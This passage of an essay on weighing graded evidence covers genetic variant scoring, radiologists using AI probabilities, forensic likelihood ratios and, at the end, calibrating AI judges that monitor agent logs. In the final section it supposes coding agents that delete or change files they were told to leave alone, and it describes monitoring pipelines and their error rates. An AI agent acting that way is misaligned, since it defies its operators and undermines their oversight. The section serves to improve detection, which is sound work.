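Eight points give more than 90% certainty at any of these priors. One benign point is enough for "likely benign" only if the prior is below about 19%, and the prior could well be higher for a patient whose symptoms closely match the gene. The draft awards separate points for how specifically a disease implicates a gene, which would correct for this if the laboratory had the clinical details and entered them.

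*A scalable approach to resolving variants of uncertain significance* (Tejura, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes the problem in terms of laboratory assays. A normal result from an assay that passes 90% of benign variants earns one benign point, even if the assay also passes 43% of pathogenic variants. With a 50% prior, 32.3% of the variants it passes would be pathogenic. With a 10% prior, the paper gives 4.5%, although its numbers work out to 5.0%.

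For predictions, this matters more than the large number of strong scores that some had feared. In the 300 people studied by Stenton and colleagues, REVEL provided supporting benign evidence for an average of 11 variants per person, moderate evidence for 29 and strong evidence for between one and two. Under the draft's ranges, a laboratory with no other evidence could classify all 42 variants as benign or likely benign.

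By a rough estimate, one of these classifications would be wrong for every five people. On the later ClinVar variants that Pejaver and colleagues used for testing, REVEL's likelihood ratio was 0.23 in the supporting benign range and 0.06 in the moderate benign range. With a prior of 4.41%, about 1% of the 11 supporting variants and about 0.3% of the 29 moderate ones would be pathogenic, which adds up to about 0.2 variants per person. Many of these would be single copies of recessive variants, which harm nobody by themselves. But the ratios come from ClinVar labels that predictions may have influenced, so the true number could be higher.

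Setting the threshold for "likely benign" at −2 points would prevent more than half of these mistakes. It would also leave 11 more variants per person uncertain, or about 95 for each pathogenic variant it kept out of the likely benign class. Garrett and colleagues accept −1 point as likely benign, but *Comprehensively Testing the Function of Missense Variation in the STK11 Tumour Suppressor*, which used classifications from the company Ambry Genetics, counted variants as benign or likely benign only if they had at least two benign points. The stricter threshold seems better for weak evidence such as a single score, because a laboratory can still reclassify an uncertain variant when other evidence arrives.

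The third phase of the pilot, which began in July 2026 and was open to everyone, could show whether the objections persist. The entries for this phase in ClinGen's update log, which run to 24 July, list no results and no change to the likely benign boundary.

### Likely pathogenic on predictive data

Biesecker and colleagues report that the variant with eight points also had "predict data only". All 25 curators called it likely pathogenic, and only two disagreed with the result. That classification seems to contradict the old instruction never to classify a variant on predictions alone.

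However, a predictor's score can't have supplied all eight points, since *Ancestry-specific performance of variant effect predictors in clinical variant classification* counts a strong score as only four on the upcoming scale. Biesecker and colleagues do not list the variant's evidence, but according to ELLA's planning document, the draft has laboratories convert a missense variant's predictor score into points, then compare the variant with known variants nearby. The other four or more points therefore probably came from pathogenic variants at or near the same position.

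If so, the two kinds of evidence may overlap. Eight points correspond to a likelihood ratio of 350, but Loong and colleagues measured only 19.6, or about four points, for a damaging neighbour combined with a REVEL comparison. Their comparison was less demanding than a strong REVEL score, and several pathogenic neighbours would be better evidence than one, so this doesn't show that eight points are too many. But if the overlap were worth three points, the variant would have five and remain uncertain. The curators' near-unanimous approval doesn't show how large the overlap is, because they were judging the class and had no measurement of it.

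Their answers make sense together. Under the rules, certainty is about 95% for the likely benign variant and 97.5% for the likely pathogenic one, but the evidence changed the odds by a factor of about 2 for the first and 350 for the second. The curators seem to have judged how much had been learned about each variant, which the final probability doesn't show.

### Checks against other evidence and against disease

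Researchers can only check whether classifications are correct against answers that did not come from the same rules. Tejura and colleagues came closer to such a check than the pilot did. They classified variants in 39 genes using only laboratory assays and calibrated predictions, then compared the results with existing classifications based on all kinds of evidence.

Of 10,228 ClinVar variants with a definite class, 69% kept it, 30% became uncertain for lack of other evidence, and 67 (0.66%) switched between pathogenic and benign. Leaving out the variants that became uncertain raises the error rate to 0.94%. Of the 67 errors, 62 were pathogenic variants that the method called benign or likely benign. With the older thresholds for assays and genome-wide thresholds for predictions, 99 variants switched between pathogenic and benign.

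Predictions may have helped decide some of the ClinVar labels, so Tejura and colleagues repeated the test on expert-panel variants that kept their class without assay or predictive evidence. With REVEL, four of 179 variants (2.23%) switched sides. With so few switches, the true rate could plausibly be below 1% or above 5%.

Tejura and colleagues then applied the method to 16,115 uncertain variants. It classified 951 as pathogenic or likely pathogenic and 11,184 as benign or likely benign. None of the 951 relied on predictions alone, but 922 of the benign classifications did. About 5% of the benign reclassifications were based on a single point from one source, and they warn that many of these will be wrong.

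A further check, which doesn't use variant labels, is whether people who carry the variants are ill. Tejura and colleagues used health records and genome sequences from about 400,000 participants in All of Us, a US research programme. For each of 17 pairs of gene and disease, they identified patients from diagnosis codes, measurements and survey answers, and excluded people with related conditions from the controls. They then calculated how much carrying a variant with evidence of pathogenicity raised the odds of disease, adjusting for age, sex and ancestry.

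Carriers of variants with at least one point from assays and predictions combined had higher odds of disease in 13 genes. Ten of these were cancer genes, and the others were linked to a heart rhythm disorder, hearing loss and a form of diabetes. This is good evidence that the points track disease, but it doesn't show that each point has the right size, because the group with "at least one point" includes variants with eight or ten. A few very harmful variants could raise the odds for the whole group even if the variants with one point were harmless.

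Chen and colleagues tested more directly whether the points were the right size. They raised the minimum step by step, and if the grades are right, the odds ratio should rise with it. The table shows the odds ratios for AlphaMissense in two genes.

| Gene | Source of the thresholds | At least 2 points | At least 3 points | 4 points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PTEN | Genome-wide | 2.30 | 2.40 | 2.36 |
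| PTEN | Similar protein domains | 2.21 | 3.12 | 5.26 |
| TSC2 | Similar protein domains | 38.03 | 129.45 | 585.68 |
| TSC2 | The gene's own | 167.65 | No variants | No variants |

In PTEN, carriers of variants that the genome-wide thresholds gave four points were ill no more often than carriers of all variants given two or more. The domain thresholds separated the grades much better. In TSC2, the gene's own thresholds gave no variant more than two points, yet carriers of the two-point variants had far higher odds of disease, so those thresholds may be too cautious. PTEN was the clearest case, and in most other genes the pattern was inconsistent. Chen and colleagues attribute this partly to small numbers of variants and to the difficulty of identifying patients from health records.

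Benign evidence is much harder to check this way. Chen and colleagues note that harmless variants should have an odds ratio of 1, however strong the evidence that they are harmless. Suppose pathogenic variants in a gene raise the odds of disease tenfold, and every variant has the same number of carriers. A group of variants with −1 point, of which 5% are pathogenic, would have an odds ratio of about 1.45, and a group with −4 points would have one of about 1.05. Tejura and colleagues measured an odds ratio of 1.61 for MSH2 variants with benign evidence under the genome-wide thresholds, but the interval, from 0.69 to 3.78, is too wide to distinguish 1.45 from 1.05.

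## How experts use a graded finding

Even correct points can lead to a wrong decision if the person who receives them gives them too much or too little weight. ClinGen's calculator adds up the points, so curators who use it don't have to weigh them. Most experts who receive a computer's finding have no such program. Researchers have closely studied radiologists, who combine an AI's output with their own reading of an image, and jurors, who hear likelihood ratios from forensic scientists.

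### Radiologists and an AI's probability

For *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues recruited 227 professional radiologists to read the chest X-rays of 324 past patients. The radiologists estimated the probability of each abnormality with the X-ray alone, with an AI's probabilities added, with the patient's clinical history added, and with both added. The researchers compared these estimates with the average opinion of five experienced chest radiologists.

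The AI was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists, so most of them would have done better by copying it. Their estimates moved 18% closer to the AI's when they could see it, but their average accuracy did not improve. Seeing the AI's probabilities made them more accurate when those probabilities were close to zero and less accurate when they were in the middle of the range. Clinical history, which the AI did not have, reduced the radiologists' average error by 4%.

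Agarwal and colleagues then compared the radiologists with a reader who follows Bayes' rule. Such a reader adds the logarithm of the AI's likelihood ratio to the logarithm of the odds from their own reading, giving each a weight of 1. The formula that best described the radiologists had different weights:

log(final odds) = 0.26 × log(AI's likelihood ratio) + 0.88 × log(odds from own reading)

Because evidence points are logarithms of likelihood ratios, a weight of 0.26 turns four points into about one. Only 16% of the radiologists said that the AI was inaccurate, so open distrust doesn't explain the low weight. Paying them for accuracy made no significant difference.

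The radiologists also treated the AI's reading and their own as independent, although both came from the same X-ray. They should have asked how much the AI's figure added to what they had already seen, which is the second ratio in the formula for dependent evidence. This mistake can even lead a radiologist to count evidence against an abnormality as evidence for it. Suppose 10% of patients have an abnormality, and the AI gives one patient a 30% chance of having it. Alone, this figure raises the odds almost fourfold. But if the radiologist can already see strong signs of the abnormality, and the AI usually gives such patients 70% when they have it, then the 30% is a reason to doubt that this patient has it.

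The table groups the radiologists' assessments by the effect of treating the two readings as independent. The error is the distance between the estimated probability and the expert panel's verdict, which counts as 0 or 1.

| Effect of assuming independence | Share of assessments | Change in error when radiologists saw the AI | Change for a Bayesian reader |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right direction, not too far | 25.1% | −0.095 | −0.208 |
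| Right direction, possibly too far | 52.4% | +0.032 | −0.010 |
| Wrong direction | 22.5% | +0.042 | −0.085 |

The radiologists' gains and losses almost cancel when weighted by these shares. A Bayesian reader's average error would have fallen by about 0.08, which is large compared with the radiologists' average error of 0.22. Giving the AI too little weight can't explain the harm by itself, because someone who makes only that mistake still moves in the right direction, but not far enough.

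The comparison is demanding because the Bayesian reader in the table uses the relationship between the AI's estimates and each radiologist's own, which the researchers estimated from the experiment's data. The radiologists had seen fifty example cases and a summary of the AI's performance. They also received the AI's estimates as probabilities, so the experiment can't show whether they would have done better with measured likelihood ratios.

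Martin (2026), in *Revisiting the ABCs of Working with AI*, reanalysed the data using 15 findings instead of the two broad ones in the main analysis. Accuracy was 90.09% without the AI and 90.61% with it, so the average benefit was again very small. Among radiologists of similar accuracy, those who were better calibrated, meaning their confidence matched their accuracy more closely, gained more from the AI. That result is plausible but somewhat fragile, because it was not statistically significant when Martin measured calibration differently.

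### Ignored when it agrees, followed when it is wrong

*Learning from an Unknown DGP* (Kovach, Martin and Tserenjigmid, 2026) reports a simpler experiment with 377 US residents. Participants looked at photographs of faces and estimated the probability that each person was over 21. They then received an AI prediction, either "More likely Over 21" or "More likely Under 21", and could revise their estimate. The researchers collected 60,252 pairs of estimates.

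Under Bayes' rule, advice of a fixed strength should change a probability most when the person is undecided. With a likelihood ratio of 4, someone at 50% should move to 80%, while someone at 5% should move only to 17%. The participants instead moved furthest when they had been nearly certain and the AI contradicted them, and less when they had been undecided. When the AI agreed with them, they often did not move at all. On average, people who already put the chance of "over 21" above 62% ignored a recommendation that pointed the same way.

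About half the participants had also learned how accurate the AI was and how often it gave each recommendation for people over and under 21. Dividing one of those rates by the other gives the likelihood ratio. The same pattern appeared in this group, so giving people these rates did not lead them to use the rates correctly. The participants were members of the public judging faces, and professionals might use such figures better.

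Radiologists in training may respond to agreement differently. *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence* describes residents who reread mammograms with an AI's output. They changed their classification in 9.7% of readings and their confidence in 19.2%, and their confidence rose much more often than it fell. The study had no group that reread the images without AI, so some of these changes may come from looking twice. If the AI and the residents were responding to the same features, residents who became more confident were counting the same evidence twice.

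Other trainees have given an AI too much weight. In *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, Atman, Uludag and colleagues (2026) gave 20 radiology residents written descriptions of 15 invented breast imaging cases. Each case came with the line "AI estimated malignancy risk: XX%" and a short interpretation. Half the residents saw a figure that fitted the case, and the other half saw one that was wrong by 33 to 80 percentage points.

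| Residents | Correct management with a fitting figure | Correct management with a wrong figure |
|---|---|---|
| All | 84.0% | 67.3% |
| Years 1 to 3 | 77.3% | 45.3% |
| Years 4 and 5 | 90.7% | 89.3% |

For malignant cases, the junior residents' accuracy fell from 92% to 48%, though each percentage rests on only 25 answers. They had some doubts about the wrong figures, rating their confidence in them at 3 out of 5, but often followed the AI anyway. The senior residents rated their confidence in the same figures at 1. The study had no condition without AI, so it can't show how much the fitting figures helped. Its error rate is also unrealistic, since a hospital would soon stop using an AI that was badly wrong in half of all cases.

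AI assistance can also help beginners. In the reader study in *Improving pediatric hip fracture detection using deep learning*, the area under the curve for three less experienced clinicians rose from 0.735 to 0.818 when they used the AI. But the willingness to follow an AI that helps beginners also harms them when the AI is wrong. *Exploring the risks of over-reliance on AI in diagnostic pathology* also identifies young pathologists as the most vulnerable group, and suggests showing a measure of confidence with the AI's output.

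The weight that radiologists give an AI also changes over time. *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology* (Goldsmith-Pinkham, Tan and Zentefis, 2026) followed 389 radiologists across 117,063 scans at one health system as it introduced an AI that flags pulmonary embolism, a blood clot in the lungs. Radiologists rejected 30% of the AI's flags in the first year and 12% by the second. They may have learned that the flags were reliable or stopped checking them as carefully, and the data don't show which. Even after years of use, some radiologists rejected half of the flags and others accepted nearly all of them.

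Overall, radiologists agreed with 84% of the AI's flags and 97% of its negative results. Careful readers should agree much more readily with a negative result than with a flag, because a negative result is more likely to be correct. In published tests, similar tools flagged 88% of scans with a clot and 14% of scans without one. If 10% of scans show a clot, a flag from such a tool raises the probability of a clot to 41%, while a negative result lowers it to 1.5%.

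In these studies, some experts give an AI too little weight and others too much, and how much weight an expert gives it depends on whether it agrees with them. The studies therefore don't suggest a simple correction, such as reporting four times the points, which a laboratory could do if every expert gave the AI a quarter of the weight it deserved.

### Likelihood ratios in court

Forensic scientists compare a trace from a crime scene, such as a fingerprint or a shoe print, with a sample from a suspect. Many of their professional bodies recommend reporting the result as a likelihood ratio for the claim that the two have the same source. *What is the best way to present likelihood ratios?* (Morrison, Bali and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 17 papers that tested whether people understand such reports. Most participants were laypeople, so the results may not fully apply to geneticists or doctors.

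The most useful measure in these experiments is the effective likelihood ratio. Researchers ask participants for their odds before and after they hear the evidence, then divide the second by the first. A juror who moves from odds of 1 to 4 to odds of 2 to 1 has used a ratio of 8, even if the scientist reported a different ratio.

Effective ratios were nearly always far too low. A reported ratio of 1 million often produced a median effective ratio of less than 10. In an experiment by Bali and others, a reported ratio of 100 produced a median below 10 whether participants received it as a number, as the chance that a random person would match, or in words. Nance and Morris gave some participants a ratio of 25 and a chart that converted prior probabilities into posterior ones. These participants' median effective ratios were between 4.1 and 5.4, no better than the 4.5 to 9.0 among participants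 without the chart.

Explaining likelihood ratios didn't help much either. Thompson and others showed participants video testimony with or without an explanation. Only 7 of the 232 participants who heard the explanation updated their odds correctly, compared with 2 of the 272 who didn't hear it. These counts leave out people who had started at even odds, whose answers are ambiguous.

Morrison and colleagues also suspect that people sort ratios into two groups, low and high, with the boundary between 100 and 450. In one of the reviewed experiments, participants responded about equally to ratios of 5 and 55, and about equally to 550, 5,500 and 550,000. The likelihood ratios for supporting, moderate and strong genetic evidence run from about 2 to 19, all in the low group, so a reader who sorted ratios this way would hardly distinguish between them.

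Some of the shortfall may be reasonable. A juror who hears of a one-in-a-million match may allow for a laboratory mistake, which is far more likely than a chance match. In seven of the papers, researchers asked about guilt, although the evidence concerned only the source of the trace. Someone can leave a fingerprint without committing the crime. Morrison and colleagues therefore caution that a low effective ratio doesn't prove that the person misunderstood the number.

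The weak evidence effect, in which people treat weak evidence for a claim as evidence against it, is harder to defend. *Helping jurors understand forensic reports*, an article from the US National Association of Science Writers, describes an experiment on mock jurors. A ratio of 4.5 made them think the defendant slightly more likely to be guilty, as it should. When the expert described the same evidence as "weak or limited" support, they thought the defendant less likely to be guilty than before. In a later experiment that Morrison and colleagues review, 64% of participants made this mistake when they got only the words, 32% when they could also see the whole verbal scale with its numerical ranges, and 13% when they got a number. Jurors may make this mistake because they assume that a prosecutor who offers weak evidence has nothing better.

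Another problem with verbal grades is that different professions attach them to different numbers. The table compares the genetic grades with a scale that Morrison and colleagues base on European forensic guidelines.

| Likelihood ratio | Genetic grade | Forensic wording |
|---|---|---|
| 2.08 | Supporting | Weak support |
| 4.33 | Moderate | Weak support |
| 18.7 | Strong | Moderate support |
| 350 | Very strong | Moderately strong support |

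Numbers can lead to a different error, the prosecutor's fallacy, which is mistaking the likelihood ratio for the odds that the claim is true. If a shoe print is 100 times more probable if the suspect's shoe made it than if another shoe did, the odds that the suspect's shoe made it are not necessarily 100 to 1. If the odds were 1 to 1,000 before the print was considered, they are now 1 to 10, a probability of about 9%.

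*Lay Understanding of Forensic Statistics* (Thompson and Newman, 2015) asked people whether certain interpretations of the evidence were correct. Of those given a likelihood ratio, 86% accepted at least one statement of the fallacy, compared with 26% of those given a verbal grade. However, some may have agreed because the false statement resembled the testimony. When researchers looked for the fallacy in people's own estimates, they found it much less often. In the video experiment, 17% of participants who did not hear the explanation committed the fallacy, compared with 13% of those who did. Training may help too. In another experiment, 15% of criminal justice professionals accepted the fallacy when they read it in court transcripts, compared with 69% of forensic medicine students.

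A more basic objection is that an expert's likelihood ratio can bring personal preference into court testimony. NIST, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, reports that two of its experts object to the use of these ratios in court for this reason. The objection is strongest when the expert chose the number by judgment. It applies less to a calibrated REVEL score because anyone can repeat the calibration, although someone still had to choose the truth set.

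### One finding in five formats

In *What is Successful Communication of Scientific Findings?*, Martire words one shoe-print finding four ways, from a flat statement that the suspect's shoe made the print to a likelihood ratio of 1,000. The table similarly words the finding about the heart patient's variant in different ways. The variant's REVEL score of 0.80 earns two points, which stand for a likelihood ratio of 4.33. "Overlap" means information the score shares with other evidence.

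| Format | Report | What the reader must supply | Likely error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw score | REVEL 0.80 | Calibration, prior and overlap | Reading it as an 80% probability |
| Probability | 32.5% likely to be pathogenic | A check of the prior behind it, and overlap | Averaging it with other probabilities |
| Likelihood ratio | 4.33 times as probable if the variant is pathogenic | Prior and overlap | Reading it as odds of 4.33 to 1, or 81% |
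| Verbal grade | Moderate evidence of pathogenicity | The number behind the word, prior and overlap | Using another field's scale, or treating weak support as evidence against |
| Points with a combining rule | +2 points, with 6 needed for likely pathogenic | A check of the prior, and any overlap the caps miss | Trusting the total when the prior is wrong |

The formats differ most when the laboratory has to combine the score with a second finding. Suppose that finding is strong and independent of the score. With points, the laboratory adds 4 to 2, and the total of 6 makes the variant likely pathogenic. With likelihood ratios, it multiplies 4.33 by 18.7 and then by the prior odds, which gives a probability of 90%. With probabilities, it has to turn 32.5% back into odds before it can multiply. A reader who instead averages 32.5% with the 67.5% that the strong finding would give alone gets 50%,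 not the correct 90%. The laboratory can't combine "moderate" with "strong" without a rule, and it can't combine the raw score with anything until someone calibrates it.

A change in the prior changes the probability but not the ratio. If the patient's prior is really 4.41%, the reported probability of 32.5% should be 17%, but the ratio of 4.33 is still right. The ratio is therefore best for a laboratory to store and pass on, while the probability is more useful to the doctor who has to act, as long as the laboratory states which prior it used.

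None of the 17 papers that Morrison and colleagues reviewed tested raw scores or points, so the errors listed for those two formats are expected rather than experimentally observed. The results for the other formats suggest that better wording alone will not prevent errors. If a reader gave the ratio of 4.33 only as much weight as the radiologists gave their AI, the heart patient's probability would rise from 10% to only 14%. Points avoid this error because the reader doesn't have to multiply.

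### Rules and discretion

One response is to combine the evidence with a fixed rule. Agarwal and colleagues estimated what would happen if a hospital used the AI's output to assign each case to the AI alone, a radiologist alone or a radiologist with AI. For one common finding, airspace opacity, the best assignment would have led to fewer costly errors than unassisted radiologists made and saved $4.90 in reading time per case. Even if a missed diagnosis were extremely costly, it would have sent only about half the cases to radiologists, most of them without AI. If radiologists had combined the evidence correctly, the best assignment would have given many more cases to radiologists with AI.

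A rule can also use the expert's judgment and leave only the arithmetic to a formula. In the same study, a formula that combined the radiologists' unassisted estimates with the AI's reached an area under the curve of 0.88, compared with 0.85 for the AI alone. A points system works similarly, since people grade the separate findings and a program adds them. However, radiologists who know that a formula will give their estimates only partial weight might exaggerate them, and Agarwal and colleagues did not test for this.

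Fixed rules also make the result depend less on which radiologist is on duty. When radiologists are free to decide, some reject half of the flags and others accept nearly all of them.

One argument for discretion is that experts may have information the rule lacks. A shadow on a chest X-ray may be pus from pneumonia, but if the patient has no cough, cancer becomes more likely. An AI given only the image can't take the missing cough into account. Experts can also notice when a rule gives a doubtful result, as 42.3% of the curators in the genetic pilot did when a single point of predictive data made a variant "likely benign". In the breast imaging study, senior residents made the right decision in 89.3% of the cases where the AI's figure was wrong, and a rule that always followed the AI would have lost those correct decisions.

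A doctor who is free to disagree with an AI, and who correctly dismisses a false alarm, may still have trouble persuading the patient. *Patient Reactions to Artificial Intelligence–Clinician Discrepancies* describes a randomised online experiment about lung scans. When a radiologist was less concerned than the AI, 47.9% of participants chose to follow the radiologist's recommendation, compared with 63% when no AI was involved.

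A sensible compromise is to let experts depart from the grade in the kinds of cases where they have shown that their judgment improves on it. *Human Expertise in Algorithmic Prediction* (2024) offers a method for finding such cases and applies it to chest X-rays. Checking every group of cases is not feasible, so the method picks out groups in which human judgment is likely to improve on the algorithms. In genetics, the equivalent would be to find the genes or kinds of evidence where curators' objections later prove correct. If a curator objects because of a fact about the patient, the laboratory can enter that fact as evidence with its own points. If the curator objects to the rule itself, changing the points for one variant would hide the problem without fixing the rule.

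This requires laboratories and hospitals to record each departure and find out later who was right, which is often difficult. In the hospital study, only 3.8% of the 35,896 patients whose first scan had an AI reading had another scan within 30 days. When the radiologist had diagnosed a clot that the AI did not detect, both found no clot on 54% of the follow-up scans. The radiologist may have been wrong the first time, or the treatment may have worked.

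## Measuring what an AI judge's verdict is worth

A laboratory can use a table to look up how many points a REVEL score earns. An AI judge is an AI model that gives a score or verdict on a case to whoever decides it, and that person usually has no such table. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026), in *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*, argue that researchers who use language models as judges rely on the models' confidence without checking it. Checking it takes little work, because most benchmarks already record a confidence score and whether each answer was correct.

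The procedure used in clinical genetics can supply the missing table. Suppose a company uses AI agents to write software. A language model reads the log of each work session and scores it from 0 to 100 for misconduct, and a human reviewer decides what to do. The company wants to know how strongly a score of 95 indicates misconduct.

### Fixing the claim and the judge

The company first has to define the claim that the score is evidence for. "Misconduct" is too vague, because two investigators could read the same log and disagree. A better claim is that the agent changed or deleted something during this session that it was instructed to leave alone, which investigators can check against the files. The company also has to choose a unit, such as a session or a day, because if an agent works twenty sessions a day, both misconduct and false alarms are more common per day than per session.

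Then the company holds the judge's model version, prompt, scale and settings constant, because small changes can affect the results. *When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify* (Afrin and Shihab, 2026) reworded a judge's prompt without changing its meaning and found that the share of unusable replies varied from 2% to 11%. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026), a test of whether models can judge research proposals, found that swapping the order of two proposals moved a model's stated probability by up to 25 percentage points. In the same test, Anthropic's Fable 5 agreed with the experts 48% of the time at its lowest reasoning effort and 60% at its highest.

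Even an unchanged judge can give different answers to the same question. *How Reproducible Are Evaluation Conclusions?* (2026) asked models to copy out the marked structure of a prompt and measured how much their repeated answers overlapped. The overlap ranged from 0.39 to 0.96, where 1 means identical. The company should therefore decide in advance how many times to run the judge on each log and how to combine the scores. A reviewer who reruns it until the score looks alarming inflates the evidence, just as a laboratory does by picking the most damaging of seven predictions.

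### Collecting labelled logs

The truth set should contain logs that the judge's developers did not use in training. The company's own recent logs are safer than a public benchmark, which may be in the training data.

The labels also have to be independent of the judge. Suppose 100 logs contain misconduct and the judge flags 60 of them. If investigators open only flagged logs, they never find the other 40, and the judge appears to catch every case. To avoid this, people who haven't seen the judge's scores should label a random sample of all logs.

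Logs of misconduct may be scarce, even though logs of honest behavior are plentiful. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) lists tests on recorded incidents, tests on simulated attacks, and audits of current internal traffic among the ways the company evaluates its monitoring. Simulated attacks can enlarge a small truth set, but they may be easier to spot than real misconduct, which would make the judge look better than it is.

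### From scores to thresholds

Tests of AI monitors often report two error rates. *AutoMonitor-Bench* (2026) defines the miss rate as the share of misbehaviour that the monitor fails to flag, and the false alarm rate as the share of benign behaviour that it flags. Together they give the likelihood ratio of a flag:

likelihood ratio of a flag = (1 − miss rate) ÷ false alarm rate

A monitor that catches 80% of misconduct and flags 4% of honest work has a ratio of 80 divided by 4, or 20. A single cut-off would also be too crude here, so the company should measure the ratio score by score, with the sliding window and cautious bounds that Pejaver and colleagues used for genetic predictors. The table uses invented data for 200 logs with misconduct and 10,000 honest ones, grouped into four wide score ranges to keep the arithmetic short.

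| Score | Logs with misconduct | Honest logs | Likelihood ratio | Cautious 95% bound | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90 to 100 | 83 | 100 | 41.5 | 33.5 | For misconduct |
| 70 to 89 | 62 | 300 | 10.3 | 8.5 | For misconduct |
| 40 to 69 | 35 | 1,600 | 1.1 | 0.8 | None |
| 0 to 39 | 20 | 8,000 | 0.13 | 0.18 | Against misconduct |

Scores from 40 to 69 are indeterminate, so the reviewer should treat them as no evidence, even though 65 sounds fairly suspicious.

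When the company publishes its thresholds, it should also publish how it got them. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) offers a checklist for such reports, which includes the size and design of the calibration set, the judge's accuracy on positive and negative cases separately, and confidence intervals with a statement of which kinds of randomness they cover. The company should also report missing scores. Afrin and Shihab recorded a neutral 0.5 whenever a judge gave an unusable reply, which one judge did 21% of the time. Their conclusions did not depend on this choice, but a monitor might give unusable replies more often on logs with misconduct, and recording them as 0.5 would conceal that. It is safer to count unusable replies as a separate category and measure that category's likelihood ratio.

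The last step is to test the thresholds on later cases. *HALLMARK* (2026), a benchmark for models that check whether citations are real, shows why. For four models that had worked well on older papers, the false alarm rate rose by 35 to 62 percentage points on papers published after the models' training data ended. The models seem to have relied partly on recall of papers from their training data, so they flagged genuine new papers as fake. If a judge catches 90% of fakes and its false alarm rate rises from 10% to 45%, the likelihood ratio of a flag falls from 9 to 2, which makes the flag much weaker evidence.

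### One score at two base rates

The cautious bound for the company's top range, 33.5, is almost exactly what Pejaver and colleagues required for strong evidence at their prior of 4.41%. If 4.41% of the company's logs contained misconduct, a score of 95 would raise the probability of misconduct in a log to about 61%.

But suppose misconduct occurs in only 1 of 10,000 logs. The prior odds are then 1 to 9,999, and multiplying them by 33.5 gives a probability of about 0.3%. The agent almost certainly didn't break its instructions in this case, even though the evidence is as strong as in the first case, where it probably did.

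Counting logs gives the same result. Out of a million logs, 100 contain misconduct. About 42 of those score 90 or more, and so do about 10,000 logs without misconduct. Anyone who took the word "strong" from the genetic scale and acted on every score of 90 or more would be wrong about 240 times for each time they were right.

### Enough to review, but not to act

A probability of 0.3% can still justify a review. Without the judge, a reviewer would have to read about 10,000 logs to find one case of misconduct, compared with about 240 in the judge's top range.

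How sure a company needs to be of misconduct before acting depends on the action. Suppose a review costs $20 and catching misconduct early saves $50,000. A review pays for itself if the probability of misconduct is above 20 divided by 50,000, or 0.04%. If wrongly suspending a whole project would cost as much as the misconduct, the company needs a probability above 50% to suspend it. Before blaming someone for the agent's behaviour, the company might want the 90% that laboratories require for "likely pathogenic".

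| Decision | Probability needed | Likelihood ratio needed from a prior of 1 in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Review the log | 0.04% | 4 |
| Suspend the project | 50% | About 10,000 |
| Assign blame | 90% | About 90,000 |

The score alone supports only the first of these. The review has to add a further ratio of about 300 to justify suspension and about 2,700 to justify blame. Finding the deleted file and the command that deleted it would easily provide that much. Rereading the same log and agreeing that it looks suspicious probably wouldn't, because the judge's score already reflects most of what is in the log. Reversible actions that do little harm fall in between, so the company might pause an agent for ten minutes on much weaker evidence than it would need to cancel the agent's project.

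Real monitoring systems also work in stages. OpenAI's starts with activation probes, which look for warning signs in a model's internal activity. A model then reviews the work, an agent investigates, a further automated investigation follows, and a human responds. Tarre (2026), in *OpenAI monitors internal coding agents for risky conduct*, reports that an earlier version reviewed tens of millions of agent logs in five months. It raised about 1,000 alerts of moderate severity, many of them caused by deliberate tests, and none of the highest severity.

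That is less than one moderate alert per 10,000 logs. The invented judge, with its 1% false alarm rate, would have raised at least 100,000 alerts on the same logs, so a much lower false alarm rate is achievable. If such a monitor also caught half of all misconduct, an alert would have a likelihood ratio of at least 5,000, enough to raise a prior of 1 in 10,000 to about 33%. But nobody can calculate the real ratio from the number of alerts, because that number doesn't show how much misconduct the monitor missed.

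### Whether models' own probabilities can be trusted

An AI judge's stated probabilities need calibration because they may be inaccurate. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (2026) tested 11 models on a range of reasoning tasks and found that they were overconfident on average, most of all on hard tasks, but underconfident on the easiest ones. If a judge has the same bias, the verdicts it gives with 90% confidence would be right less often for complicated logs than for simple ones, much as a REVEL score can mean different things in different genes.

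*ConfidenceBench* (2026) compared 15 models on 200 questions using the Brier score, the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome (0 or 1). Lower scores are better, and always answering 50% scores 0.25. The most accurate model was not the best calibrated, and several models with reasonable accuracy did worse than a baseline of calibrated random guesses. Two models beat the human tester. Larger models and more reasoning effort generally gave better calibration, but newer models were not always better than older ones. Poor calibration is therefore avoidable, but a company can't infer good calibration from a model's accuracy or release date.

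Both studies asked models to rate their confidence in their own answers to questions with known solutions. Judging someone else's work may be different, and *Assessing and Mitigating Miscalibration in LLM-Based Social Science Measurement* (2026) warns that such results carry over imperfectly to tasks with subjective labels.

Afrin and Shihab had 13 models state the probability that another model's answer was correct, in eight kinds of task from mathematics to summarisation. They scored these probabilities with the Brier score, where lower is better and always answering 50% scores 0.25. The eight judges in the main test, all small open models, averaged 0.414, which is far worse than always answering 50%. Four somewhat larger models averaged 0.299. Claude Sonnet 4.5, released by Anthropic in 2025, did best with 0.232, only slightly better than always answering 50%. The study did not include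 today's strongest models, which might do better.

### Recalibrating a judge for a new task

A simple formula can often improve poorly calibrated probabilities. Temperature scaling divides the logarithm of the stated odds by a fixed number. Dividing by 3, for example, reduces a stated 95% to 73%. Any number above 1 moves overconfident scores towards 50%. Platt scaling also adds a constant, which can move all the scores up or down. Both methods require labelled cases to set these numbers.

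Afrin and Shihab chose the numbers on one task and applied them to another. They also tried choosing them using just 16 labelled cases from the new task. The table covers the 448 transfers in their main test. A transfer "got worse" if the new probabilities had a higher Brier score than the judge's original ones.

| Method | Source of the labels | Average change in Brier score | Transfers that got worse |
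|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature scaling | Another task | −0.147 | 13% |
| Temperature scaling | All seven other tasks | −0.163 | 17% |
| Temperature scaling | 16 cases from the new task | −0.171 | 9% |
| Platt scaling | Another task | −0.052 | 34% |
| Platt scaling | 16 cases from the new task | −0.136 | 12% |
| Platt scaling, adjusted for a new base rate | Another task | +0.023 | 49% |

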